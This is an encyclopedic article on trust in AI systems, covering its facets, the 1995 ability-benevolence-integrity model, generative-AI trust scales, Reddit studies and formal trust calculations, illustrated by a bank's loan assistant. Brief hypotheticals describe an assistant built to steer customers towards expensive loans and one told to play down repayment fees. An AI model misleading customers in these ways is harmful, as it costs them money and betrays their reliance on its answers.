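# Trust in AI systems: its facets, its objects and its formal definitions

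## What it means to trust something, and why AI complicates it

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude of a person, an organisation or a program that depends on an AI system and expects it to perform well. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists, sociologists and lawyers all study it, and the European Union and other governments have made "trustworthy AI" a policy aim. People who say they trust a chatbot may mean that its answers are usually right, that it serves their interests, or merely that they have stopped checking. They may be referring to the chatbot itself, the company that made it, or the bank on whose website it appears. Someone who trusts a plumber in one of these ways usually trusts the plumber in the others too. This is often not true of an AI system, because several organisations contribute to one answer and the reader sees none of them at work.

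### A relation with four places

People rarely trust anyone without limit. They might trust a babysitter with a child but not with the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, trust is therefore usually a relation with three parts, which the political theorist Russell Hardin puts in a formula: one party (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) to do something. In *The Justification of Trust in Conflict*, the political philosopher Forst (2022) adds a fourth part, the context in which the trustor trusts the trustee with the task.

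For Forst, the context includes the parties' past dealings, the power each holds over the other, social norms about when trust is appropriate, and sanctions. A buyer trusts a car dealer mainly because the dealer seems honest, but the law of sale protects the buyer if the dealer is not. Forst argues that if the dealer were motivated mainly by fear of the law, the relation would turn from trust into control.

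The political scientist Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, thinks that three places are enough, because context, such as a neighbourhood or a legal system, helps to cause trust, and a definition of trust should leave out its causes. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since anyone who prefers three places can write the context into the task. Giving context its own place is still useful in practice for AI systems, because the same model can perform the same task well in one setting and badly in another, for instance when customers write in a different language or the bank changes its contracts. A trustor who never specifies the context can easily go on trusting the model after the setting has changed.

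### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, namely whether it deserves trust for a given task. Either can exist without the other, since people trust swindlers and may not trust an honest stranger. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics, and found that many used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. The largest group, 108 papers, dealt with transparency and explanations. Many of those assumed that explaining a system would build trust in it, although existing experiments did not clearly support this. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for what the system is like and others for what the user perceives it to be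 like. Here the word has only the first meaning.

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one feels about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and links them through a model taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance can therefore occur separately. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may have to use software from a company they distrust because their employer has bought it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) concludes from such cases that researchers who want to know how people use AI advice must measure the behaviour itself, since a questionnaire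 about trust will not reveal it.

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, and some infer that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it.

Definitions of trust usually require that the trustor be vulnerable and uncertain. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A trustor with nothing to lose has no reason to care whether the trustee performs, and one who already knows or controls the result has no need to trust. Checking the trustee's work reduces the uncertainty, so it also reduces the need for trust. A manager who reads every letter before it goes out may still rely on the clerk who drafts them, but past some point the manager is trusting their own reading rather than the clerk.

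Bauer argues that trust can involve risk even when the trustor feels certain, because the estimate is the trustor's but the risk comes from the trustee, who may still fail. This answers a puzzle about the requirement that trust involve uncertainty. If trust is an estimate of how likely the trustee is to perform, someone who puts that likelihood at 100% seems to run no risk, and so not to trust at all.

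### Facets and loci

A statement of trust leaves open what the trustor expects, and of whom or what. A *facet* is one of the distinct expectations that trust contains. The sociologist Bernard Barber separated two facets in 1983, in definitions that Lee and See reproduce. One is the expectation that someone will perform a role with technical competence. The other is the expectation that they will meet a moral duty to put others' interests before their own. A *locus* (plural *loci*) is whoever or whatever the trustor trusts, such as a set of training data, a model, a developer or an overseer.

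Confusion between facet and locus is older than the debate about AI. Bauer describes a dispute among political scientists over the forms of political trust. One side classified them by the considerations behind the trust, such as strategic ones, and the other by the institution trusted, such as a parliament or a government. Bauer concludes that the dispute rested on a misunderstanding, since the two sides were classifying different things.

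Facets and loci vary independently. A customer may think a developer is highly competent but wholly self-interested, and so expect its software to calculate correctly but steer people towards more expensive loans. A charity with good intentions might build a debt-advice model that cannot calculate compound interest. More testing would help the charity's clients but do little for the developer's customers, whose complaint is about the software's purpose. This independence also explains why people often use a product while distrusting its maker, a habit that Duenser and Douglas discuss. Someone may judge the three loci differently, disliking a company's values but thinking well of its product's track record and having confidence in the regulations that bind the company.

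AI systems multiply the places where trust can be put because companies now build them in stages. Most start from a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. The developer first gathers the data, which for a language model is mostly text. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the model's numerical settings, often billions of them, until the model predicts the text well. In fine-tuning, the developer or another firm trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or ratings, for example to make it answer politely or use the vocabulary of lending. Someone then builds an application around the model, with standing instructions, a search function over company documents and a chat window. Finally, a deployer offers the product to users. Each stage adds a possible trustee and a possible source of error. An answer may be wrong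 because the data were out of date, because the model was fine-tuned on another lender's terms, because the search function retrieved an old contract, or because the deployer never tested that kind of question.

Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, give a similar list of things a user might trust: the provider, the competence of the developers, the particular tool, the training data, and the tool's output for a single prompt. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, extends the network to include the gatekeepers of online platforms and regulators.

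### A bank's assistant

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI assistant that runs on company A's foundation model, which company B has fine-tuned for banking. A customer asks whether repaying a loan early carries a fee. The customer is the trustor, the task is to state the fee correctly, and the context is this customer's loan under the bank's current terms. The assistant is the obvious trustee, but the customer is also relying on company A, company B and the bank.

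The following figures are invented. The assistant's answer is right 95% of the time. A right answer saves the customer effort worth 20 euros. Acting on a wrong one costs 400 euros. Checking the answer against the loan agreement costs 5 euros, and the example assumes that the check catches every error. Write *p* for the probability that the answer is right. The customer then has three courses, with these average results:

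- ignore the assistant: 0
- act on the answer unchecked: 20*p* − 400(1 − *p*)
- check the answer first: 20*p* − 5

If the assistant is right 95% of the time, acting unchecked loses 1 euro on average (19 euros gained, 20 lost), because one mistake costs twenty times what a right answer saves. Checking first gains 14 euros on average. Checking is best when *p* is between 25% and 98.75%. Below that range the assistant is not worth consulting, and above it the check costs more than the errors it prevents.

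### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. In the example, a customer who believes that the assistant is right 95% of the time has calibrated trust. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two errors in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See connect these errors to miscalibrated trust, since too much trust in a system's capabilities can lead to misuse and too little can lead to disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

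The bank's customers can err in the same directions. A customer who thinks the assistant is 99% accurate will act on its answers without checking them and lose 1 euro per question on average, whereas checking would have gained 14 euros. One who thinks it is 20% accurate will ignore it and forgo the 14 euros. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, warns that such under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance and attracts less research. A customer with poorly calibrated trust can still make the right decision. One who believes the assistant is right only 60% of the time is badly mistaken but will still check its answers, as they should.

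Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy does not tell the customer whether today's answer is among the 5% that are wrong. Raees and Papangelis so favour a stricter standard, appropriate reliance, under which people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. They found 22 experimental studies that measured it objectively. Seven studies reported that interventions to improve it helped, five that they did harm, and six that they had no clear effect. Lee and See argue that a user's trust should also distinguish between a system's functions, a property they call specificity. The assistant might be excellent on opening hours and poor on repayment fees, and a single figure for both would hide that.

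People seem to calibrate their trust better when they find out whether the advice they received was right. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from large language models. Those who then learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice, while the others showed no significant adjustment. Trust started high, so experience had more room to lower it than to raise it. The bank's customer may not get this feedback until the bank charges an unexpected fee, long after the conversation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, points out that much research records trust as one overall self-report, whereas calibration is a comparison between trust and what the system can do. A customer survey that recorded only trust would therefore tell the bank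 little about calibration.

### One definition or a shared word

Scholars disagree about whether one definition could cover all these uses. Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey (2022), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, list ten definitions from different fields. In a study of online shopping, trust is a set of beliefs about integrity, benevolence, ability and predictability; in one on public safety networks, it is a kind of social capital; and in one on blockchain, it is the willingness of both parties to carry out an agreement. Lukyanenko and colleagues took this variety as a sign that the field lacked a foundation, and tried to supply one from systems theory. Bauer proposes defining trust as the trustor's estimate of the probability that the trustee will behave as the trustor prefers, and trustworthiness as the actual probability. Forst looks for a more general core concept that democratic,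 economic and scientific trust each fill out in their own way. He argues that if the disciplines' uses deserve the same word, someone must be able to say what they share.

Others doubt that this can succeed. Pope (2024) argues in *The Conditions of Trust* that definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions run into counterexamples, and defends a pluralist view instead. Baratella, Amaral and colleagues deny both that there is only one relation of trust and that it is a three-place relation. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) finds that trust is an unstable concept in law, and that its object has shifted from one area of digital governance to another.

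Tropmann-Frick and colleagues propose treating trust as a boundary concept, an idea loose enough for several disciplines to work with while each keeps its own meaning. Computer scientists look for measurable properties, such as robustness. Sociologists study a relationship that develops between people, institutions and machines. Philosophers ask who must answer for a failure. Lawyers tie trust to the control of risk, though the word "trustworthiness" appears in only two articles of the European Union's AI Act, one on the law's purpose and one on voluntary codes of conduct. *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by worldview instead, with technocrats treating trust as a matter of measurement and critics treating it as a question of power. It too recommends keeping several meanings in use.

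The rival single definitions give some support to this caution, because they disagree about what can be a trustee. Bauer allows a car, a plane or even a die. Forst requires a trustee that responds to reasons, and speaks of reliance when someone counts on a machine. The bank's assistant easily qualifies under Bauer's definition but probably not under Forst's, so choosing between them would settle by definition a question that needs an argument. Treating trust as a boundary concept avoids this problem, but people can then use the same word to mean different things. The bank's engineer, lawyer and customer could all call the assistant trustworthy when the engineer means its test score, the lawyer its compliance with the AI Act, and the customer that the bank does not hide its fees. They don't need to agree on a definition to clear this up, but each has to say who is trusting what, with which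 task, in what context, and what they expect of it.

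## Ability, benevolence and integrity: a model of trust between people applied to machines

The best-known list of facets comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) developed it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. More than a quarter of American companies were then introducing self-directed teams, and managers who could no longer watch their staff had to trust them instead. Lee and See later called their definition of trust the most widely used and accepted one. Researchers have since applied the model to automatic controllers, office software and language models, and have changed it to do so.

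### The 1995 model

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on that party whether or not they can monitor or control it.

Three perceived qualities of the trustee increase this willingness. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. A company may trust a gifted analyst with its calculations but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trustee seems to want to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A dealer who pursues profit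 at all costs keeps to a principle, but only a trustor who accepts that principle would see the dealer as having integrity.

Mayer and colleagues drew the list from earlier literature, not from an experiment. They compared 23 accounts, some naming a single quality and one naming ten, and argued that the longer lists reduce to these three. For example, loyalty and openness come under benevolence, while fairness and keeping promises come under integrity. They also noticed a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility depends on intelligence, character and goodwill.

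Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. An employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to a skilled and principled mentor who has no particular attachment to them. A kind mentor who doesn't know the company could damage the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues leave open how low one quality can be before trust fails. They describe a manager who treats other people badly but repeatedly favours one employee. That employee may see no reason to doubt the manager, or may wonder when the manager will betray them too.

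The employee's decision depends partly on their *propensity to trust*, a general willingness to trust others that varies with personality, upbringing and culture. Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee. After that, Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter early, because third parties can report on it, and benevolence to matter more as the two get to know each other.

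Whether the trustor then acts depends on *perceived risk*, which here means the possible gains and losses in the situation, apart from the trustor's beliefs about this particular trustee. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor takes the risk, for instance by handing an important account to a subordinate. The outcome then affects how the trustor sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. If the subordinate loses the account, the manager will think less of whichever of these seems to have been at fault.

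Trust *T* is a function of the trustee's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity and the trustor's propensity to trust, and the trustor acts when *T* is greater than the perceived risk *R*. Mayer and colleagues do not specify the function or a scale for comparing *T* with *R*. The model therefore predicts whether trust will rise or fall, but not by how much.

### Why trust is separate from its causes and effects

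Mayer and colleagues complained that earlier researchers had confused trust with its causes and effects. It was unclear, for example, whether risk was a cause of trust, a part of it or a result. In their model, someone who is slow to trust anyone may rate a colleague's ability, benevolence and integrity highly and still be reluctant to depend on that colleague. A researcher who measured only those three perceptions would miss this reluctance.

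Behaviour is an equally poor substitute for trust, since people also rely on colleagues they distrust, for instance when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees will not risk bringing bad news to that boss. People also take risks without trusting anyone, as farmers do when they plant crops and hope for rain.

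The bank customer's behaviour can change while their trust in the assistant stays the same. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and a wrong answer costs 400 euros, the customer does best to check its answers. If it were just as accurate but a wrong answer cost only 40 euros, acting without checking would gain 17 euros on average and checking 14, so the customer would do better to stop checking. Someone who watched only their behaviour would wrongly record a rise in trust. Mayer and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people about their willingness to be vulnerable and to observe separately what they do, counting monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk.

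Lee and See, who treat trust as an attitude, object that a "willingness" is already an intention to act, and that intentions can depend on workload or self-confidence as well as on trust. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because in the 1995 model the trustor still has to weigh trust against perceived risk, so trusting someone is not the same as intending to take any particular risk.

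### From colleagues to machines

The 1995 definition applies to a trustee whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". This excludes a thermostat but might include a chatbot whose users believe that it has a will of its own. Engineers who wanted to use the model for ordinary machines could not count on users believing this, so they replaced the three qualities.

Lee and See use three bases of trust that Lee and Moray identified in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it does so. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Users can infer one basis from another, for instance by watching what a machine does to work out how it operates. Lee and See expect trust with several bases to be more robust than trust with only one.

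In 2011, McKnight and colleagues proposed another set for information technology in general: functionality, reliability and helpfulness. *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) lines up the three lists as follows. The last column, added here, shows what each translation leaves out.

| People (Mayer and colleagues) | Automation (Lee and See) | Technology (McKnight and colleagues) | What is lost |
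|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a domain | Performance: what the system does | Functionality: what the technology can do | Very little |
| Integrity: keeping to principles the trustor accepts | Process: how the system works | Reliability: consistent operation | Whether the principles are acceptable |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the trustor good | Purpose: why the designers built it | Helpfulness: usefulness to the user | Goodwill towards this trustor |

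The terms in each row of the table match only approximately. McKnight's reliability appears beside integrity, but Lee and See count reliability as part of performance, and they put it there when they sorted an older list that included the term. Mayer and colleagues sorted the same list and put it under integrity. A survey item such as "the AI is reliable" could therefore count as evidence about either facet, depending on whose classification a researcher uses.

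Replacing benevolence with purpose, in the third row, loses much more. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions, whereas loyalty and benevolence are the most central elements of trust between people. Their solution is that a machine embodies the intentions of its designers. A judgement about its purpose is therefore partly a judgement about the people who made it. The content of the facet also changes, because benevolence is goodwill towards one particular person, while a design purpose is the same for every user and may not favour any of them. Suppose a lender builds an assistant to steer customers towards expensive loans. A customer who asks it about loans is using it as its designers intended, so by Lee and See's definition its purpose supports trust, even though Mayer and colleagues would say that it lacks benevolence.

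Purpose is even harder to apply to foundation models, because their developers build them for many tasks at once. The intention that matters to the bank's customer is the bank's, but the bank did not design the model. Process is also hard to apply. An operator could in principle learn the rules of an automatic pump controller, but nobody wrote a language model's behaviour as a set of rules, so the customer can judge it by little except its answers.

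Helpfulness does not imply intentions, which makes it hard to distinguish from functionality. A calculator is helpful in this sense, though nobody would say it cares about its user.

These problems might be a reason to apply ability, benevolence and integrity only to machines that talk. Lee and See expected people to attribute motives to automation as it became more sophisticated and began to speak. Choung and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lankton, McKnight and Tripp that found that a questionnaire about trust in people works better than one about trust in technology when the technology seems human.

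Many researchers on language models still use the 1995 framework of Mayer and colleagues. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers whose abstracts mentioned trust and found 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness, some of them only implicit. Six of the 18 drew on Mayer and colleagues. One of the six came with a warning that applying benevolence to technology risks treating it as human. Another added predictability as a fourth quality, although Mayer and colleagues had argued at length that predictability is not enough for trust. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues question whether a 30-year-old framework suits AI at all. They counted the terms that these definitions associate with trustworthy AI, and the most common were transparency, explainability and reliability, the first two of which have no obvious place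 among ability, benevolence and integrity.

### A trust scale for generative AI

Surveys can show whether users of generative AI separate these facets, and researchers usually analyze the answers with factor analysis. This method looks for a few underlying variables, or factors, that would explain the correlations between people's answers to many questions. An exploratory analysis finds how the questions group together, and a confirmatory analysis tests whether the same grouping fits the answers of new people.

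Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, used both to develop the Human-AI Trust Scale. They began with 63 statements from existing questionnaires on trust in people, robots and computers, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They then surveyed adults in China and the United States between November 2024 and April 2025. The exploratory analysis used 1,546 people and the confirmatory analysis another 1,426, with each sample divided almost equally between the countries. Twenty-two statements survived, in four groups:

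- Affective trust covers warmth and attachment ("AI is my close friend").
- Competence trust covers performance ("The AI is reliable").
- Benevolence and integrity, which formed a single factor, cover matters such as whether one can confide in the AI.
- Perceived risk covers suspicion and expected harm ("The AI is deceptive").

The four-factor model fitted the second sample well. Three of the four factors resemble parts of the 1995 model, but affective trust does not. Mayer and colleagues consider whether the trustee cares about the trustor, whereas most of the affective items measure whether the user feels close to the AI. A person can feel close to someone who does not care about them, and this may usually be the case with a chatbot.

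Sun and colleagues also sorted the second sample into six profiles by their pattern of scores.

| Profile | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High on all three trust factors, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling competence trust, otherwise low trust |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High on competence and on benevolence and integrity, but little affection |
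| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust throughout, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust throughout, and high perceived risk |

Sun and colleagues take the rational trusters as evidence that competence trust and affective trust are separate, but the group shares suggest that this separation is uncommon. Only the rational trusters and the uncertain distrusters, who together make up 13.4% of the sample, have clearly different levels of trust across the three factors. The other respondents have similar levels of trust on all three, whether high, moderate or very low. For most of them, asking a single question about trust would lose little information.

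Sun and colleagues recruited from online panels and excluded people who had never used generative AI, so the shares do not describe either country's population and may over-represent enthusiasts. Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to be low-risk trusters. However, people with the same underlying level of trust answered some statements differently depending on their country, so comparing average scores needs care.

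### Why benevolence and integrity merge

An earlier questionnaire, the Trust in AI Scale, also merges benevolence and integrity. Choung and colleagues built it on the three qualities of the 1995 model, but their analysis combined these two into "human-like trust" and kept competence apart as "functionality trust". *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reused the questionnaire and tested a version that kept all three qualities separate. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, where 1 would mean that they were statistically indistinguishable, so the study returned to two factors.

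One explanation is that users lack the evidence to distinguish benevolence from integrity. Mayer and colleagues expect people who work together to learn about each other's integrity from what others report, and about each other's benevolence as their relationship develops. For example, an employee can see the difference when a manager is kind to her and ruthless to everyone else. Few users can compare how a chatbot treats them with how it treats other people, and they have little reason to think that it favours them. They are left with a general impression of whether the system means well.

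The choice of statements may matter as much. In the Human-AI Trust Scale, the statements in the combined factor are about whether the AI would keep a secret, want to listen, refrain from criticising the user in front of others, take worries seriously and avoid knowingly harming the user's organisation. No statement covers whether the AI keeps to principles that the user accepts, which is how Mayer and colleagues define integrity. A statement that comes close to their definition of benevolence, "My needs and desires are very important to AI", ended up under affective trust. Sun and colleagues interpret the combined factor as institutional trust, the sense that a technology is normal to use and has safeguards behind it, but that is hard to see in the wording, which better describes a discreet friend. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the 1995 qualities than the factor's name suggests.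 The correlation of 0.966 is better evidence, since that questionnaire started from the three qualities.

A factor analysis can only find facets that its questions cover. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) wrote statements for five possible facets: competence, benevolence, integrity, social and emotional responsiveness, and transparency. After testing these on 934 people in China, they arrived at ten statements in three groups, which they call instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. Again, neither benevolence nor integrity formed its own group. Transparency did, although it is not among the four factors of Sun and colleagues.

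Two qualities can be distinct even when people's ratings of them are very highly correlated. The bank's assistant could follow its published rules exactly while those rules served the bank at the customer's expense, and a consumer organisation would want to record the two findings separately. For a survey of customers, though, one combined facet is probably enough, and some later accounts use one called alignment.

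### Perceived risk, or distrust

Sun and colleagues use the term "perceived risk" differently from the 1995 model. Mayer and colleagues use it for the stakes of a situation, whoever the trustee is. A customer with a large loan faces more risk than one with a small loan, even if both think equally well of the assistant. This risk makes trust necessary and helps determine whether the trustor acts on it, but it is not one of the facets. Lai and colleagues likewise treat the stakes of a task, which their interviewees often mentioned, as a consideration that surrounds trust, outside the scale itself.

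By contrast, three of the five statements in Sun and colleagues' factor are about the AI being deceptive, the AI behaving in an underhanded way and the respondent being suspicious of it. Only the other two mention harm or risk. Sun and colleagues say that the factor reflects distrust, and "distrust" would have been a better name for it.

They also argue that distrust is more than a lack of trust. The high-risk trusters scored high on both trust and distrust, and people who trusted strangers more tended to trust AI more but were no less suspicious of it. Scharowski and Perrig reached a similar conclusion from an experiment in which 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. They found that a widely used questionnaire, meant to measure a single quantity, measured trust and distrust as two separate ones.

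There are simpler explanations for the findings of Sun and colleagues. All five of their distrust statements are unfavourable to AI and the other 17 are favourable, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. This tendency alone could make respondents appear to trust and distrust AI at once. Mixed feelings may also concern different facets of trust. Sun and colleagues suggest that people who use AI for companionship may trust its emotional support while distrusting its commercial motives. The 1995 model can describe this as high ability and low benevolence, without treating distrust as a separate attitude. The only people it cannot easily describe are those who both trust and distrust the same quality in the same trustee, and a scale with no questions about commercial motives cannot identify them.

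### What people mention on Reddit

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines what people bring up unprompted, whereas surveys show how people respond to facets that a researcher has chosen. The researchers collected 197,618 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit discussion groups, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They narrowed 37 candidate dimensions from the literature to six for trust and seven for distrust. Paid annotators labelled a sample, with five people reading each post, and 2,583 posts remained after quality checks. The researchers used these labels to choose language models to classify the whole collection.

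Trust and distrust were almost equally common. The chosen model classified 29% of posts as expressing trust, 28% as expressing distrust, 7% as expressing both and 36% as expressing neither. The balance shifted around major model releases, but neither trust nor distrust stayed more common for long.

The dimensions were distributed far less evenly. Among posts that expressed trust, alone or with distrust, 91% mentioned competence, 72% familiarity, 48% reliability, 24% benevolence and 16% integrity. The pattern was similar among posts that expressed distrust, of which 68% mentioned unreliability, 41% opaqueness and 8% malevolence. Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that users care more about whether generative AI works than whether it is morally good.

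Models classified dimensions much less accurately than trust and distrust. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels, the chosen model averaged 0.49 across the 13 dimensions, and models often scored below 0.30 on integrity and transparency. The chosen model could therefore have missed many mentions of integrity. However, the human annotators also marked competence about five times as often as integrity, compared with about six times for the model. The annotators struggled with abstract dimensions too, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but competence is clearly the more common topic.

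The fact that people write more about competence does not show that it matters more to trust. They write about what they notice, and a wrong answer is easier to notice than a hidden motive. Someone may take a chatbot's honesty for granted, never mention it, and stop using the chatbot at the first sign of deceit. Pessianzadeh and colleagues suggest that users may also include ethical concerns in their judgements of performance. A user who writes that a chatbot lied may mean only that it was wrong, and the researchers' own "deception" category covers both dishonesty and hallucination, the confident invention of false statements.

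In the 1995 model, familiarity, the second most common dimension of trust, belongs to the feedback from earlier outcomes rather than to the trustee's qualities. The trustor learns about the three qualities through this feedback. The Reddit posts are consistent with that part of the model, because personal experience was by far the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting AI.

### The bank's customer

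Suppose the customer who asks about the repayment fee has never used the bank's assistant before. Their trust then depends mostly on their propensity to trust and on the bank's reputation. Ability is whether the assistant can find and read the terms of this loan. Integrity is whether it states the fee plainly, as a rule of honest dealing would require. Benevolence is whether anyone involved wants this customer to pay less. It makes little sense to ask whether the software wants this, and the bank may well earn money from the fee.

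The assistant says there is no fee. The customer repays the loan without checking, and the bank charges a 400-euro fee. Under the 1995 model, the customer should revise their view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity. The assistant may have retrieved an old contract, which would be a failure of ability, or the bank may have told it to play down fees, which would be a failure of integrity.

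The two cases look the same to the customer. A colleague who gives bad advice can explain it, and others can say whether the colleague has done it before. The assistant's explanation would come from the same system that made the mistake. Even a customer who guesses the right facet has to decide whom to blame. Mayer and colleagues limited their model to one trustor and one trustee, so it has no rule for dividing the blame among the assistant, the bank and the two companies behind the model.

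## Trust as a quantity or a set of beliefs that a program can compute

The 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues has no scale for trust. A manager can work without one, but a program deciding whether to accept another program's help needs something it can calculate. Distributed artificial intelligence, the study of groups of programs that work together, began to face this problem in the early 1990s. Sociologists had already treated trust as a probability, which gave the field a starting point.

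### Trust as a probability

In 1988, Diego Gambetta defined trust as the belief that someone is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. The probability is the trustor's own estimate, as in Bauer's definition.

The higher the stakes, the more likely cooperation must be before someone relies on it. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quotes Gambetta's example of a soldier who walks about in a trench in sight of the enemy. The soldier needs an extremely high degree of trust that the enemy will observe an unspoken truce, because a mistake may harm him far more than lying low would.

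In 1990 James Coleman turned this comparison into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee performs, *G* what the trustor gains in that case, and *L* what the trustor loses otherwise, both compared with not trusting at all. Trusting pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. The trustor should therefore trust when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

For the bank's assistant, with 400 euros to lose and 20 to gain, the left side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the right side is 400/20, or 20. Acting on an answer without checking it therefore narrowly fails the test. If the assistant were right 97% of the time, the left side would be about 32 and it would pass, although checking first would still pay better.

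The same rule gives a break-even probability. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), following Snijders and Keren, calculate it as the sure payoff minus the bad payoff, divided by the good payoff minus the bad payoff. For the bank's customer this is 400/420, or 95.2%. This assumes the customer is risk neutral, meaning that 10 euros for certain and an even chance of 20 are equally attractive. A more cautious customer would require a higher probability.

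The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If the customer has asked the assistant 40 questions and later learned the right answers, two mistakes would suggest an accuracy of 95% and one mistake 97.5%, so the difference of one answer determines whether unchecked reliance seems worthwhile. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg describe trust between people as a decision under uncertainty, not risk, because nobody knows the probability that the other person will reciprocate and people have to use rough estimates. Coleman's rule does not specify where such estimates come from or how they should differ between tasks.

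### Marsh's trusting agents

Marsh tried to fill this gap with formulas simple enough to build into a program. They use three kinds of trust, each a number from −1 up to, but not including, +1:

- Basic trust is an agent's general readiness to trust, derived from all its experience. It resembles the propensity to trust in the 1995 model.
- General trust is the agent's trust in one particular other agent, whatever the task.
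- Situational trust is its trust in that other agent for the task at hand. Marsh's example is a brother whom one would trust to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane.

On Marsh's scale, zero means that an agent neither trusts nor distrusts another, perhaps because they have never met. A value of −1 means complete distrust, which normally requires some bad experience. Marsh excludes +1, which would mean blind trust, because trusting someone involves weighing them up, and an agent with blind trust no longer does that.

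Two more numbers describe the task. Utility (*U*), from −1 to +1, is what the agent stands to gain. Importance (*I*), from 0 to 1, is how much the task matters to the agent at the moment. A win at dice in Las Vegas would have very high utility, but playing has little importance because nobody can rationally expect to win. The importance of revising for an exam may rise sharply from one week to the next.

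To estimate its situational trust, the agent multiplies three numbers:

situational trust = *U* × *I* × *T*

Here *T* is the agent's estimate, from its memory of similar situations, of its general trust in the other agent. An optimistic agent takes the highest value it remembers, a pessimistic one the lowest, and a realistic one the average.

The agent then works out a cooperation threshold from the risk it perceives (*R*) and the competence it perceives in the other agent (*C*):

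threshold = *R* / (*C* + *T*) × *I*

If the two agents have done similar work together before, *C* is the other agent's average performance in that work. If they have only done different work together, *C* is the average from that work multiplied by *T*. If they have never met, *C* is the trusting agent's basic trust multiplied by the importance of the task.

The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. *And so, to Calculations*, a later chapter on the model, describes this as comparing how much trust the agent has with how much it needs.

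Marsh works through the case of an agent that needs help with a piece of furniture too heavy to move alone. It has worked with the other agent before and trusts it fairly well, with *T* = 0.63. It sets *U* = 0.8, *I* = 0.5, *R* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.7. This gives:

- situational trust: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252
- threshold: 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5 = 0.150

The agent accepts the help. If the two regularly return each other's favours, Marsh lowers the threshold by a further percentage, in this example by half, to 0.075.

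In a second case, the agents hardly trust each other (*T* = 0.25) but have strict orders to move the furniture, which raises *I* to 0.85. With *U* still at 0.8, *R* = 0.3 and *C* = 0.8, situational trust is 0.17, below the threshold of 0.243, so the agent refuses. Since the job has to get done, Marsh adds a safeguard, such as continual assessment of the other agent's work.

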